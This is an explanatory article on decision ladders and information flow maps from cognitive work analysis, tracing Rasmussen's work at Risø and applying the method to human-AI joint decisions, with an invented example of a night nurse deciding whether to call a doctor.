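# Decision ladders and information flow maps for analysing decisions shared by people and AI

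## What are decision ladders and information flow maps?

A decision ladder is a diagram of the information gathering, judging and planning that a decision requires, whether a person or a machine does it. An information flow map shows one strategy for carrying out part of that decision. Both come from cognitive work analysis, a method used in cognitive engineering, which is the design of tools and roles around the thinking that work requires. The ladder began in the 1970s with studies of power-station operators and electronics repairers. Analysts now also use both diagrams to show where an AI system enters a person's decision, what information the person and the system each have at that point, and where the exchange between them can fail.

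A control room might buy either of two AI aids to help a dispatcher choose an ambulance crew for a heart attack. One checks the call against the list of crews and flags that nobody has confirmed whether the nearest crew can perform resuscitation. The other displays only "send ambulance 12". A person makes the final choice with either aid, so the control room can truthfully claim "a human in the loop", the usual phrase for an arrangement in which a machine does not act without a person. But the dispatcher's work is quite different, because with the first aid she still has to compare the crews and weigh the delay. The second aid has already done this and gives her the conclusion, perhaps without its grounds. A failure of the first aid leaves missing data unnoticed, while a failure of the second gives her a wrong answer when she may have no answer of her own to compare it with.

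Rasmussen and Goodstein drew this contrast before present-day AI, in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (1987). They separated neutral information, which describes a plant and its intended states without steering the operator, from messages that form part of the decision-making: advice, recommendations, instructions and, at the far end, direct orders. Neutral information leaves little doubt about who decides. The form of a recommendation, they argued, also assigns authority and responsibility, whatever its content. The missing-data aid is near the neutral end, though even a warning about a gap draws attention to that gap and away from others.

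### Origins at Risø

Jens Rasmussen was an engineer in the electronics group at Risø, Denmark's laboratory for research on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, traces how the group's work on the reliability of reactor instruments led Rasmussen, from 1961 on, to study the people who used them. Designers could not foresee every combination of rare faults, and installing spare equipment for each one would have cost too much. A flexible operator could handle the faults that the design did not cover. But operators also made slips and misread unfamiliar situations, and Rasmussen and a colleague called the human element "the imp of the system".

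To learn how operators reached decisions, Rasmussen collected verbal protocols, which are records of what people say about their work as they do it. The protocols from power-station control rooms contained surprisingly little reasoning. *The human data processor as a system component* (Rasmussen, 1974) reports that operators mostly said what condition the plant was in or which task came next, and seldom explained how they had worked this out. Highly trained operators already had a guess about the state of the plant and mostly glanced at the instruments just to check it.

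Rasmussen therefore laid out the steps a novice would have to take between the first signal and the final action, and described trained people by the steps they skipped. His diagram alternates activities, such as observing or identifying, with the states of knowledge they produce. In 1969 he had sketched a cruder version from accident records. He described the new one as very idealised, since real activities overlap and people jump backwards as well as forwards.

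Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, described the diagram as a "ladder of abstraction", with one leg going up for analysing a situation and another coming down for planning actions. The same paper drew on 40 protocols from electronics technicians looking for faults. Unlike the operators, the technicians voiced their reasoning in detail, and they used very different methods for the same job. Where taking a measurement was unpleasant or risky, they reasoned carefully from how the device was built and how it worked. In the ordinary workshop they made a rapid series of checks, judging each reading on its own using a rough mental map of the signal paths. They kept to this routine even when thinking about the readings they already had would have saved them work. Information flow maps record such differences between methods for the same job.

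Verbal protocols provide limited evidence about thinking. Rasmussen treated those of process operators only as a guide or an intermittent indication of what the operator was doing, because much of skilled performance is never put into words. The decision ladder began as a way to organise such observations and had not been tested as a theory of the mind.

*Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) drew on years of studies in a wider range of workplaces: process plants, electronics workshops, libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies. Kim Vicente's textbook *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999) arranged the material into the five phases that most analysts now follow.

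Researchers' interpretation of the decision ladder has changed over time. In a 1974 caption, Rasmussen presented it as a model of "human processing activities". By 1987, Rasmussen and Goodstein were using it for a decision maker who could be a human or a computer. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), a paper on AI in military and emergency work, states, citing both Rasmussen and Vicente, that the ladder does not model anyone's internal processing. It treats the ladder as a design template, abstract enough to include the contributions of both people and machines. This later interpretation lets an analyst put AI on the diagram, but this calls for some caution because the steps are still based on what a human novice would need to do. A trained network may go from raw data to a recommendation without following any similar steps.

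### The five phases, and what "formative" means

Cognitive work analysis looks at a kind of work from five sides:

1. Work domain analysis sets out what the system is for and which physical and social means it has, without assuming any particular event.
2. Control task analysis sets out what must happen in situations that recur, and its diagram is the decision ladder.
3. Strategies analysis sets out the different ways of doing each task, and its diagram is the information flow map.
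4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis examines how the work can divide among people and machines, and how they can coordinate it.
5. Worker competencies analysis sets out what the people in the system need to be able to do and to know.

The second phase identifies what has to be done, and the third identifies how it could be done. Finding out whether the nearest crew can perform resuscitation is a control task. The dispatcher can do it by radioing the crew or reading the duty roster, and a program can do it by querying a staff database. An analyst who wrote "radio the crew" into the control task would have fixed both the method and the actor (the person or machine that does the work), ruling out the program before anyone had considered it. Keeping the two phases separate leaves room for a machine to do a human task using a strategy that no human would use. Doing them in order also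 stops a designer from comparing strategies before knowing what task they are for.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* restricts control task analysis to broadly predictable contexts, in which an analyst can establish the goals beforehand. If an accident brings in hundreds of people with chemical burns of an unknown kind, the dispatchers must first work out what their goals are, and the first phase helps more with that than the second.

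All five phases are formative, meaning they describe how people and machines could do the work, given the constraints on it. Descriptive analysis records how people do it now, and normative analysis sets out how they ideally should. The 2023 paper explains the difference with Edwin Hutchins's field study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship, the USS Palau. Hutchins's step-by-step record of how the crew and their instruments fixed the ship's position is an excellent account of one position fix. It does not cover the day the gyrocompass failed and the crew reorganised the whole task, which Hutchins also witnessed. Such a record depends on the event the observer happened to see and on the equipment in use at the time.

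The dependence on equipment is the more serious problem for anyone designing with AI. A description of present work carries both good and bad habits into the new design, and the new tool then changes the behaviour it was meant to support. The 2023 paper adds that analysts had had few chances to watch people work with AI. Such chances are more common three years later, but analysts still can't observe people using a system that hasn't been built. They do still need some description of existing work to learn the constraints, which Rasmussen learned by listening to operators and technicians.

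### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen also sorted human performance into three kinds, which the fifth phase uses to describe what a job demands of people. In Kant's summary, skill-based behaviour is sensory and motor performance that runs without conscious control, rule-based behaviour follows stored procedures and rules of thumb from experience, and knowledge-based behaviour is explicit thinking and planning in unfamiliar situations. An ambulance driver steering through traffic is using skill-based behaviour. A dispatcher who hears "chest pain" and immediately looks for a crew trained in resuscitation is using rule-based behaviour. The same dispatcher needs knowledge-based behaviour for the unknown chemical burns, because she has no procedure for them and must reason from what she knows about injuries, equipment and distances.

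One person may show all three kinds of behaviour in a single shift. A trained person's shortcuts on the ladder are largely rule-based, in that a familiar cue leads straight to a task and the person skips the steps in between. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that people other than novices probably rarely went through every step up and down the ladder. But they wanted displays that would push experienced operators to do so, because quick responses don't cover every situation and a hasty response in a dangerous plant is risky. An AI recommendation can have the opposite effect. If ambulance 12 has been the right answer on a hundred earlier calls, accepting what the screen shows may become another of the dispatcher's rules.

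### Levels and stages of automation

Most research on people and machines describes how they share a task by the level of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-point scale in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published the version that became standard.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts alone |
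| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own criteria call for it |
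| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

The aid that recommends ambulance 12 is at level 4. The missing-data aid doesn't fit the table, because it offers no options but still provides some help. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by adding four stages at which a machine can do part of the work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The missing-data aid helps with acquiring information, and the recommending aid helps with the choice. Many researchers combine level and stage into a degree of automation, which rises with higher levels and later stages, but *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, treats "level" and "degree" as synonyms. Critics have also attacked the whole idea of such scales.

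The stage of a decision that AI handles affects how likely people are to end up out of the loop, meaning that they have lost track of what an automated system is doing and can no longer step in well. The National Academies committee concluded from experiments on simulated tasks that AI that helps people understand a situation is least likely to cause this. AI that recommends may help if people can easily see the reasons for its advice, though it can also bias their decisions. AI that takes over an entire function, from gathering data to acting, leaves people furthest out of the loop.

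Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a colleague has just said that a bridge is closed, but the dispatcher still sends the ambulance whose route crosses it because the screen recommends that one. If nobody in the room had known about the closure, following the recommendation would still have been a mistake, but not automation bias. To apply the term, an observer has to know what evidence the person had at the time.

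A decision is joint when a person and a machine each contribute something the outcome depends on, and at least one result passes between them. The contribution may be a fact, an interpretation, a shortlist, a choice or an act. A handover is the point at which a state of knowledge or the next activity passes from one to the other. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* gives a hypothetical case from ambulance dispatch. A machine picks the closest crew that can perform resuscitation. The dispatcher notices that a crew without that training is closer, and sends both so that the closer crew can do what it can until the other arrives. The dispatcher has built on the machine's answer to reach a solution the machine did not propose. The decision is joint whether or not the two count as teammates, a question the paper leaves aside.

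People and automation can work in the same plant without sharing a decision. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe an automatic system that shuts a plant down in an emergency while operators try to keep it running within safe limits. Each side has its own goal and its own ladder, and neither depends on the other's results. If the operators must also check that the shutdown works and intervene if it does not, the two sides share a single decision. Rasmussen and Goodstein count the designer as another party to that decision, because the designer settled part of it years before.

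### From automation to machine learning

Much of this literature uses the term "automation" where a reader today would expect "AI". *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard for designing equipment around its users, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. A machine-learning system can fit that definition, but its behaviour comes from statistical patterns in training data rather than rules an engineer wrote, so some of the older findings apply to it less well than others.

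Findings about human attention are the most likely to apply to teams of people and AI. People who watch a reliable machine while doing something else tend to miss its failures, and the explanation for this doesn't depend on how the machine works inside. Even so, the National Academies committee says only that such findings "may be relevant" to these teams.

Claims that depend on properties of the machine need a separate argument. The FAA standard requires an automated system to tell its user about failure or degradation, which is possible only if the system can detect its own failure. But a learned model given data unlike its training data may return an answer that looks like any other. Levels 5 and 6 depend on a person being able to judge the suggestion in time, but *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites Go and chess grandmasters who could not tell, at least not quickly,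 whether a computer's move was brilliant or a blunder.

The three-way partnership of designer, operator and computer is even harder to apply to trained networks. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted operators to know the reasons behind a plant's design so they could judge when to override its protection, and they complained that these reasons often survived only in the minutes of old project meetings. The designer of a trained network can explain the choice of data and training objective, but the reasons for a particular output may never have existed in a form that anyone could write down.

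## How is a decision ladder drawn and read?

On a decision ladder, boxes stand for activities and ovals (circles in older versions) for states of knowledge. They alternate from the first sign that something needs attention to the action that deals with it. Analysts fold this linear sequence in the middle, which leaves space between the two legs for shortcuts. The left leg covers analysis, the right leg covers planning and action, and the top between them covers weighing options and goals.

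The table below follows the ladder up the left leg, over the top and down the right leg. Rasmussen attached the questions to the steps in 1976. Naikar's *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2010) uses newer names for some of the states, and the table mostly uses those.

| Part | Activity | Question that starts it | State of knowledge it produces |
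|---|---|---|---|
| Left leg | Activation: detecting a need to act | | Alert |
| Left leg | Observing information and data | What's going on? | Information |
| Left leg | Identifying the present state of the system | What lies behind it? | System state |
| Top | Predicting consequences | What's the effect? | Options |
| Top | Evaluating the options against goals | Which goal to choose? | Chosen goal |
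| Top | Choosing the target state | Which is then the goal state? | Target state |
| Right leg | Defining the task | What change would bring that state about? | Task |
| Right leg | Planning the procedure | How to do it? | Procedure |
| Right leg | Executing | | |

Rasmussen's diagram had "ambiguity" where newer versions have options, and "ultimate goal" where they have a chosen goal. Newer versions also add an oval at the top for goals, the standing aims against which the decision maker evaluates the options. Choosing a target state has no box of its own. Once the decision maker has settled which goal comes first, the option that best meets it becomes the target state.

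### Up one leg and down the other

In the control rooms that Rasmussen described in 1974, activation could come from a warning signal or from the operator's own feel for the process, which drew on the clicking of relays and the noise of the recorders as well as the instruments. An operator who felt it was time for a certain step started partway along the ladder, and only one who was surprised by a signal had to start at the bottom.

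In the observation step, operators collect uninterpreted facts, such as a pressure, a temperature or the position of a valve. Nobody can take in every instrument in a control room, so they always have to select. In the identification step, they use these facts to work out what state the system is in, for instance that coolant is leaking. They can do this by matching the readings to a set they have learned, by tracing the fault through the layout of the plant, by reasoning from causes to effects, or by guessing and testing the guess. The ladder does not specify which method they use. Operators often go back for more readings during identification, but by then they have a suspicion and look only for readings relevant to it.

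How far identification has to go depends on its purpose. If a plant is producing more heat than it can remove, an operator can make it safe by cutting the power, whether the cause is a faulty input or a loss of coolant. Finding the broken component can wait until the plant is stable. An analyst who writes "identify the fault" on a ladder therefore needs to know whether the decision is about safety or repair, because each requires identifying a different system state.

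Much of the interest in the left leg comes from accidents. Naikar's essay *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2011) describes how Rasmussen reviewed 29 accident cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport in the late 1960s. Human error accounted for about three quarters of them, and the errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. In nearly all the cases, workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. That judgement was made in hindsight, when the right answer is easier to see, but it explains why the ladder separates the readings from the system state they indicate.

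At the top of the ladder, the decision maker considers what the state will lead to. There are usually several kinds of consequence, such as damage to the plant, lost output and disruption to other work. The action that limits one may worsen another, so someone has to decide which matters most. Rasmussen included in this step the operator's view of what others expect of him about cost and risk, so a company's attitude to expensive shutdowns can affect the decision even when the facts are the same. He thought that trained operators needed to reach the top only in very unusual situations, but that skipping it in a critical situation could be disastrous.

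The right leg goes from the desired state back to physical details. A target state describes how things should be, a task is the change that would make them so, and a procedure is the series of steps that carries out the task. For an overheating tank, the target state might be a temperature below 80 °C, the task to increase the flow of cooling water, and the procedure to start the standby pump and then open its valve. A different procedure could accomplish the same task. Rasmussen also thought it mattered whether a step could be undone, since an operator can experiment if mistakes are reversible but otherwise has to plan.

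Naikar says analysts rarely use a decision ladder to show sequences. They use it to show everything the work may require, and people can enter it at any point, skip parts or move from right to left. The arrows, however, make a ladder look like a record of one person's thoughts in order, and critics have attacked it as a model of the mind.

### Shunts and leaps

A shunt runs from an activity to a state of knowledge further along the ladder than the activity would normally produce. Rasmussen's 1976 diagram shows several that start from observing. An operator may look at the panel and see directly what state the plant is in, what task needs doing, or, through a cue learned in training, which procedure to carry out. Identification can also lead straight to a procedure, if an instruction sheet lists the condition and the remedy together. The lowest path, which Naikar classes as skill-based behaviour,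 runs from activation straight to execution, as when an alarm triggers a preset response.

A leap runs from one state of knowledge to another with no activity in between. For example, a technician who knows that a filter is blocked knows at once that it needs changing. Rasmussen's diagram does not show leaps, which he attributed to associations built up through experience.

Later work does not always use the terms in the same way. Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues, in *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to the Design of Rapidly Reconfigurable Interfaces*, describe a shunt as going from a circle to a square, the opposite of Rasmussen's direction. Their example is a simple military simulation in which some units find targets and others deal with them. On the full route, someone records a target's position and type, works out the threat, sets a priority and assigns a unit. The shortest route goes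 from recording the target to dealing with it, with no assessment of threat or priority.

Some shortcuts go backwards. In one record from the start-up of a power-station boiler, the operator frequently thought of a task first and then checked whether the plant was ready for it, often as a yes-or-no question. If it was, he carried out the task and looked again to see whether it had worked. On the ladder, this path starts near the bottom of the right leg, crosses to the left and comes back.

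Experts use shortcuts because deliberate reasoning is slow and can handle only a few items at a time, whereas they can recognise a whole panel as a pattern. Rasmussen explained this with two mental processors, one conscious and sequential, the other subconscious and parallel. Whether or not that theory is right, people were observed to reason consciously only when they noticed that they were uncertain. Otherwise, they took a shortcut or accepted the state they had reached and stopped.

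This makes a lack of doubt risky. Rasmussen distinguished information that characterises a state, which usually accompanies it, from information that defines it, which sets it apart from every other state. A shortcut based on characterising information fails when a different state produces the same signs. Rare faults are especially dangerous because operators have had little chance to learn their signs and may mistake them for a familiar fault. He thought displays could make operators uncertain and so prompt them to go back to the steps they had skipped.

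### An invented example: whether to call the doctor

This case and its ward rules are invented and are not a guide to treatment. A newly qualified nurse is looking after a 67-year-old man two days after a bowel operation. At 6 p.m. his pulse was 84 beats a minute, his temperature 37.2 °C and his blood pressure 128/76. At 10 p.m. the readings were 96, 37.9 °C and 116/70. At 2 a.m. they are 112, 38.6 °C and 102/60. The ward requires nurses to call a doctor if the pulse goes above 130 or the systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure figures, drops below 90. Neither has happened, so she has to decide for herself.

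Two standing goals belong in the oval at the top of her ladder: preventing harm to the patient, and keeping the only doctor on duty free for the patients who most need a doctor.

| Activity | What the nurse does | State of knowledge | What she then knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Counts the pulse on the 2 a.m. round | Alert | At 112, something about this patient has changed |
| Observing | Measures temperature and blood pressure, reads the earlier values, checks the wound dressing | Information | All the readings above; the dressing is dry |
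| Identifying | Compares the changes with the causes she has learned | System state | He is getting worse, probably from an infection that is affecting his circulation; internal bleeding is less likely but possible |
| Predicting consequences | Projects the last four hours' change forward to 6 a.m. | Options | With a pulse of 128 and a systolic pressure of 88 in prospect, he could stay on four-hourly checks, move to half-hourly checks, be under the doctor's care within half an hour, or be with the emergency team now |
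| Evaluating | Weighs a delay in treatment against 15 minutes of the doctor's time | Chosen goal | Protecting the patient comes before sparing the doctor |
| Choosing the target state | Picks the option that meets this goal without using the emergency team | Target state | The doctor has examined him by 2.40 a.m. |
| Defining the task | Works out what has to change | Task | Get the doctor to the bedside and keep a close watch until she arrives |
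| Planning the procedure | Puts the steps in order | Procedure | Page the doctor; report the three trends, the operation and the suspected infection; ask her to come by 2.40; repeat the readings every ten minutes; call the emergency team if the systolic pressure drops below 90 |
| Executing | Makes the call at 2.10 a.m. | | |

After the call, the repeated readings take her back to the left leg of the ladder. If the systolic pressure is 94 at 2.20, she has new information, a more worrying system state and perhaps a different option.

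Each state adds something to the one before it. The suspicion of infection goes beyond the readings alone. It doesn't settle how quickly a doctor should come, because that also depends on how fast the patient is getting worse and what else the doctor has to do. If the nurse had put the doctor's time first, she could have used the same readings and diagnosis to justify checking the patient again at 2.30. A colleague who disagreed with her would need to know whether they disagreed about the patient's condition or about the goal, and the ladder shows these separately.

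An experienced nurse on the same ward might take the three readings, notice the man's flushed face and know immediately that he needs a doctor. On the ladder, this is a shunt from observing to the task. She already has a procedure for such calls, so she picks up the phone at 2.02. Her shortcut skips:

- the information as a separate set of readings and trends
- identifying the system state, including the comparison of infection with bleeding
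- predicting what the readings will be at 6 a.m. and setting out the options
- evaluating the options and choosing between the two goals
- the target state, with its deadline of 2.40
- working out the task from the target state

Another experienced nurse might first conclude that an infection is affecting the man's circulation and then know at once that he needs a doctor. This is a leap from system state to task. She can tell the doctor what she suspects, while the nurse who took the shunt may have to work that out on the phone when the doctor asks.

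Both shortcuts save about eight minutes and usually lead to the right action. But suppose someone had started a blood transfusion at 1.30. A bad reaction to the blood can also cause fever, a fast pulse and falling blood pressure. The doctor would still need to come, but stopping the transfusion would be more urgent than making the call. The three readings are characteristic of an infection but do not define it. A nurse who stopped to ask what else could cause them would be more likely to notice the bag of blood hanging beside the bed.

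On real wards, nurses may also not call for help at all. Many hospitals have rapid response teams, which come to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward deteriorates. Braaten (2015), in *Hospital System Barriers to Rapid Response Team Activation*, reports that calling these teams more often has been associated with lower mortality, yet many hospitals call them infrequently, which research has linked to hospital, team and nursing factors. A nurse may correctly see that her patient is getting worse and still hesitate because she expects criticism for a needless call. An analyst would put that expectation at the top of a ladder, among the things she weighs, and more training in reading vital signs would not remove it.

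### Gathering the content

The people who do the work can't simply list what belongs in the boxes and ovals, so analysts often start with the critical decision method, an interview about a particular incident the person handled, usually an unusual one. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues used it to study how fire commanders and other experienced people decide. The interviewer asks which cues mattered, which options existed, which ones the person considered, and how the goals shifted during the incident. Naikar points out that these questions closely match the parts of a ladder, and she and her colleagues adapted the method to build ladders for military systems.

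In one of Klein's cases, a truck had overturned on a highway and its ruptured fuel tank was on fire. The heat had melted the road signs, another truck stood 50 feet away, and a passer-by was trying to get the driver out. The commander expected an explosion and a danger to life. His goals were to complete the rescue, put out the fire and block the traffic, and he decided to help with the rescue and call for more units. Naikar transferred the whole account to a ladder, which had a place for the cues, expectations, goals and decisions even though the original record used none of the ladder's terms.

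An interviewer could ask the nurse what first caught her attention, what she looked at next, what she thought was wrong and what would have persuaded her to wait. The last question often brings out an option that she rejected too quickly to remember considering. But her answers are reconstructions, and if she knows that the patient turned out to have an infection, she may recall suspecting it earlier than she did. People also have some knowledge that they can't report in any interview. Rasmussen gave the example of a combination lock on a bicycle. After years of use, an owner who tries to recall the code may be unable to open the lock until he turns his back on it and thinks of something else.

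Observation helps with this because an observer can note what people look at and in what order, even when they couldn't say themselves. But actions are easier to observe than knowledge, so Rasmussen combined observation with verbal protocols. He analysed these with a shorthand version of the ladder, marking a cross wherever an operator mentioned an activity and a circle wherever he stated something he knew. The marks showed which parts of the ladder people used most and where they leapt. A nurse who says "he's brewing something" has given the analyst a system state, as the operators did, but the analyst still has to find out which readings led her to it.

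Documents supply much of the rest. An observation chart lists what nurses should measure, a policy gives the limits for calling a doctor, and a rota shows who is available to come. Accident reports can show steps that people missed. The analyst still needs to talk to staff because, as Rasmussen remarked, operators tend to improve on their instructions, and the analyst needs to know both the instructions and the improvements. If two nurses describe different paths, the finished ladder should include both.

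### Writing states of knowledge as questions

All of these methods depend on work that people already do. For a system that does not exist yet, the states of knowledge are hard to specify. The nurse's ladder contains a pulse of 112, but other patients will have different pulses and problems, and no analyst could list every combination. Describing the activities instead doesn't solve this, because spelling out how someone identifies a state means choosing a strategy, and strategies belong to the next phase of the analysis.

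Naikar and two colleagues ran into this problem when they analysed a planned early-warning aircraft for the Australian military. They wrote some decisions as sources of information and others as the tasks that would result, and readers had to infer many of the decisions. In *Designing safe and effective future systems*, Elix and Naikar (2008) took a more consistent approach and wrote each state of knowledge as a question. The question stays the same across situations, and the answer is what somebody knows on a particular occasion. For example, the ladder includes "What is the patient's pulse?" for every patient, and the answer for one patient tonight might be 112 beats per minute.

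They tried this on an uncrewed aircraft, not yet built, for watching Australia's coastal waters. They wrote one ladder for each function of the aircraft and found it easiest to fill in the states in the following order, which differs from the order a decision maker would reach them in. The examples, some shortened, come from the ladder for flying and navigating.

| Order | State | Form | Example |
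|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals | A statement of the goal and its constraints | To get to the required destination safely and efficiently |
| 2 | System state | A question about the situation | What is the effect of the weather on the aircraft's performance? |
| 3 | Information | A question about one class of facts | What are the weather conditions? |
| 4 | Alert | Is there…? | Is there a threat to the aircraft's safety? |
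| 5 | Options | Is it possible…? | Is it possible to change the route? |
| 6 | Chosen goal | Is this goal, under this constraint, my chosen goal? | Is getting to the required destination safely my chosen goal? |
| 7 | Target state | Should…? | Should the route change? |
| 8 | Task | Which, where or how…? | Which routes will get the aircraft there safely or efficiently? |
| 9 | Procedure | What steps are needed…? | What steps are needed to implement the required route? |

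The goal comes first because it determines what is relevant in the rest of the ladder. The analyst works out which assessments of the situation someone would need to pursue the goal, and then which facts those assessments require. The analyst could also start with the instruments, but would then have to check whether each item they show matters. Alerts come after information because they are the few facts that would need immediate attention. The flying ladder has 22 questions under system state and only one under alert.

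Elix and Naikar also give a test for telling information from system state. A question is about information if answering it takes only one class of facts, and about system state if it takes at least two. The weather conditions are information, but their effect on the aircraft is a system state, because working it out takes facts about both the weather and how the aircraft is flying. On the hospital ward, "What is his temperature?" is about information, and "Is an infection affecting his circulation?" is about system state. Analysts still have to decide what counts as a class, which Elix and Naikar say may vary with the system and the purpose of the analysis.

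Some parts of a decision ladder are less informative than others. On the flying ladder, all eight options reappear as target states, with "Is it possible?" changed to "Should?" The repetition still separates what could happen from what ought to happen, and a person might know the first without being entitled to decide the second. In the questions about the chosen goal, a yes to safety means only that safety takes priority this time, not that efficiency is given up.

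Older methods of task analysis also use questions. Elix and Naikar compare their ladder with a decision-action diagram, a kind of flow chart, in which one question is whether a feeder is balanced and steady. That question has three permitted answers (yes, too high and too low), and each leads to a fixed next step. The ladder's questions have no list of permitted answers and can come up in any order, so the ladder suits situations that the analyst hasn't foreseen. The disadvantage is that an engineer can check a flow chart for completeness but can't check an open set of answers.

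No one could check these ladders against real flights, either. Elix and Naikar interviewed people who operated an existing maritime patrol aircraft and took part in engineering workshops for the new system, and they acknowledged that the method still needed validation. Experts on the old aircraft can say whether a question about fuel or weather is sensible, but they can't know which questions will arise only because the crew is no longer on board. The method lets designers write a ladder before a system exists, but that ladder is a forecast of the work, and they should expect to revise it once people start using the system.

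### The contextual activity template

A hospital or an aircraft has many decision ladders, and some of them apply only at certain times or places. Analysts show when and where each ladder applies on a contextual activity template, a grid with work situations along the top and work functions down the side. A situation is a time, place or phase of the work, such as a night shift. A function is something the work has to accomplish, such as detecting that a patient is deteriorating.

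Each function has a dashed box around the situations in which it can occur, and a circle with bars extending from it marks the situations in which it typically does. The difference between the two shows which habits people could change without changing the equipment or the rules. In the simulation that Jenkins and colleagues describe, the situations are searching for targets in the field, working in the command centre and dealing with targets in the field. Units can record a target's position and type only while searching. Anyone can calculate the threat a target poses in any of the three situations, though this typically happens during the search. A commander could therefore move the threat calculation to the command centre, but not the recording.

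For the surveillance aircraft, Elix and Naikar used the phases of a mission as situations, beginning in the hangar and on the runway. The functions included planning the mission, flying and navigating, identifying targets, and collecting and passing on intelligence. A glossary explained the main problem in each function. Each function had its own ladder, and its row in the grid showed the situations where that ladder would have to apply. Jenkins and colleagues put small ladders inside the grid and highlighted the parts typically used in each combination of situation and function.

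Lin (2010) drew up a template for a hospital's inpatient medicine team. On the invented ward, the function of detecting deterioration would extend across the day shift, the night shift and the journey to a scan. The same questions would apply in all three, but the answers could differ a great deal. During the morning round the doctor is already at the bedside, so the nurse can speak to them directly. At 2 a.m. the nurse has to phone a doctor and perhaps wait. In the lift on the way to the scanner, the nurse may have no chart showing how the readings have changed since the evening.

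## What does an information flow map add?

A decision ladder includes a step for identifying the state of a system but doesn't show how to do it. An information flow map shows one way. It covers a small part of the ladder, such as getting from the readings to the system state, and sets out the operations and information used to do this. Each way is a strategy, and the same part of the ladder can have several, each with its own map. Strategies analysis means finding these strategies and working out what each one requires.

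Designers need this detail because two people with identical decision ladders may need different help with the same task. A technician who looks for a fault by following the signal through a television set needs a circuit diagram marked with the normal voltages. One who recognises faults from the picture needs to see it.

### What the map contains

Rasmussen described the ways people process information about a physical system in terms of data, a model and rules. The data are current values, such as voltages and temperatures. The model represents how the system's structure relates those values, and the rules determine what to do next. An information flow map shows these as separate items, with arrows leading from them to the operations that use them and then to the results. Analysts can also set out the same content as a table, like this one for the technician who follows the signal.

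| Operation | Information it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose where to measure | Diagram of the signal path; parts still under suspicion; a rule for choosing | A test point |
| Measure | The test point | A reading |
| Compare | The reading; the normal value at that point | "Good" or "bad" |
| Narrow the search | The judgement; the diagram | A shorter list of suspects |
| Decide whether to stop | The list of suspects | The faulty part, or a return to the first row |

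To read the map, an analyst follows the arrows round the loop and checks at each operation whether the person or machine doing it has everything the operation uses. If the diagram doesn't give normal values, this strategy stops at the third row, however good the meter is. Unless somebody writes down the list of suspects, it exists only in the technician's head, and an interruption could make the technician forget it.

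Rasmussen distinguished four forms that the model can take. A physical model, like a street map, shows where things are and where one can measure. People typically use it when a detailed procedure guides most of what they do. A functional model adds the laws that connect one reading to another, which people need to predict what the system will do. A state model stores sets of readings that belong together, such as those typical of a power failure. A behavioural model is a stored impression of how familiar objects respond over time, and much of it is subconscious. Two people looking at the same readings may therefore be using different knowledge, and a display that suits one may be of little use to the other.

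### Searching by structure or by symptoms

Rasmussen's 1986 book divided diagnostic strategies into topographic and symptomatic search. A topographic search compares the system with a template of normal operation, while a symptomatic search uses the symptoms to find the fault. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2003) used the same division in a review of computer systems for fault diagnosis. The division applies to programs as well as people because it concerns the information a search uses.

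**Topographic search** follows the structure of the system. The searcher picks a point on the path of the signal, water or power and judges whether the reading there is normal. In a simple chain, the fault lies at or before that point if the reading is bad, and beyond it if the reading is good. The search ends at a part with a good input and a bad output. Because the searcher only has to know what normal looks like, this strategy can find a fault that nobody has seen before.

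It does need many observations, which can be hard to get in a large plant. In *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant*, Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues (1974) pointed out that operators often can't measure conditions along a flow path directly. They have to derive them from other control room instruments, often guided by a drawing from the files. If the plant has already shut down, the abnormal readings may also have disappeared, so the researchers raised the need to "freeze" the data from before the shutdown.

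**Pattern recognition** is the quickest form of symptomatic search. The searcher sees a set of signs and recalls the fault that goes with it. This depends on experience of the fault and on seeing the signs together. Goodstein and colleagues criticised alarm systems that print alarms in time order, because the list mixes alarms from different parts of the plant. On a conventional panel, operators could see the alarms as a pattern and get a first idea of where the trouble was.

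Recognition can go wrong when the true explanation is not among the patterns a person knows. Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, borrowed an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande was mapping an area of sky when he found that one star had moved since an earlier night. Stars do not shift like that, so he crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second and carried on. He had seen Neptune, half a century before it was recognised as a planet. Rasmussen saw similar behaviour in the accident reports, where operators tended to distrust instruments that indicated an improbable but dangerous condition.

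**A decision table** lists combinations of signs and the fault that goes with each. The searcher checks the signs one at a time to find the matching row. A beginner can do this without understanding the system, but someone must work out the rows beforehand. The if-then rules in the expert systems of the 1980s did a similar job. Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that such rules often came from the shortcuts of experienced people, so a program could contain a veteran's quick responses but lack the understanding the veteran would use when those responses failed.

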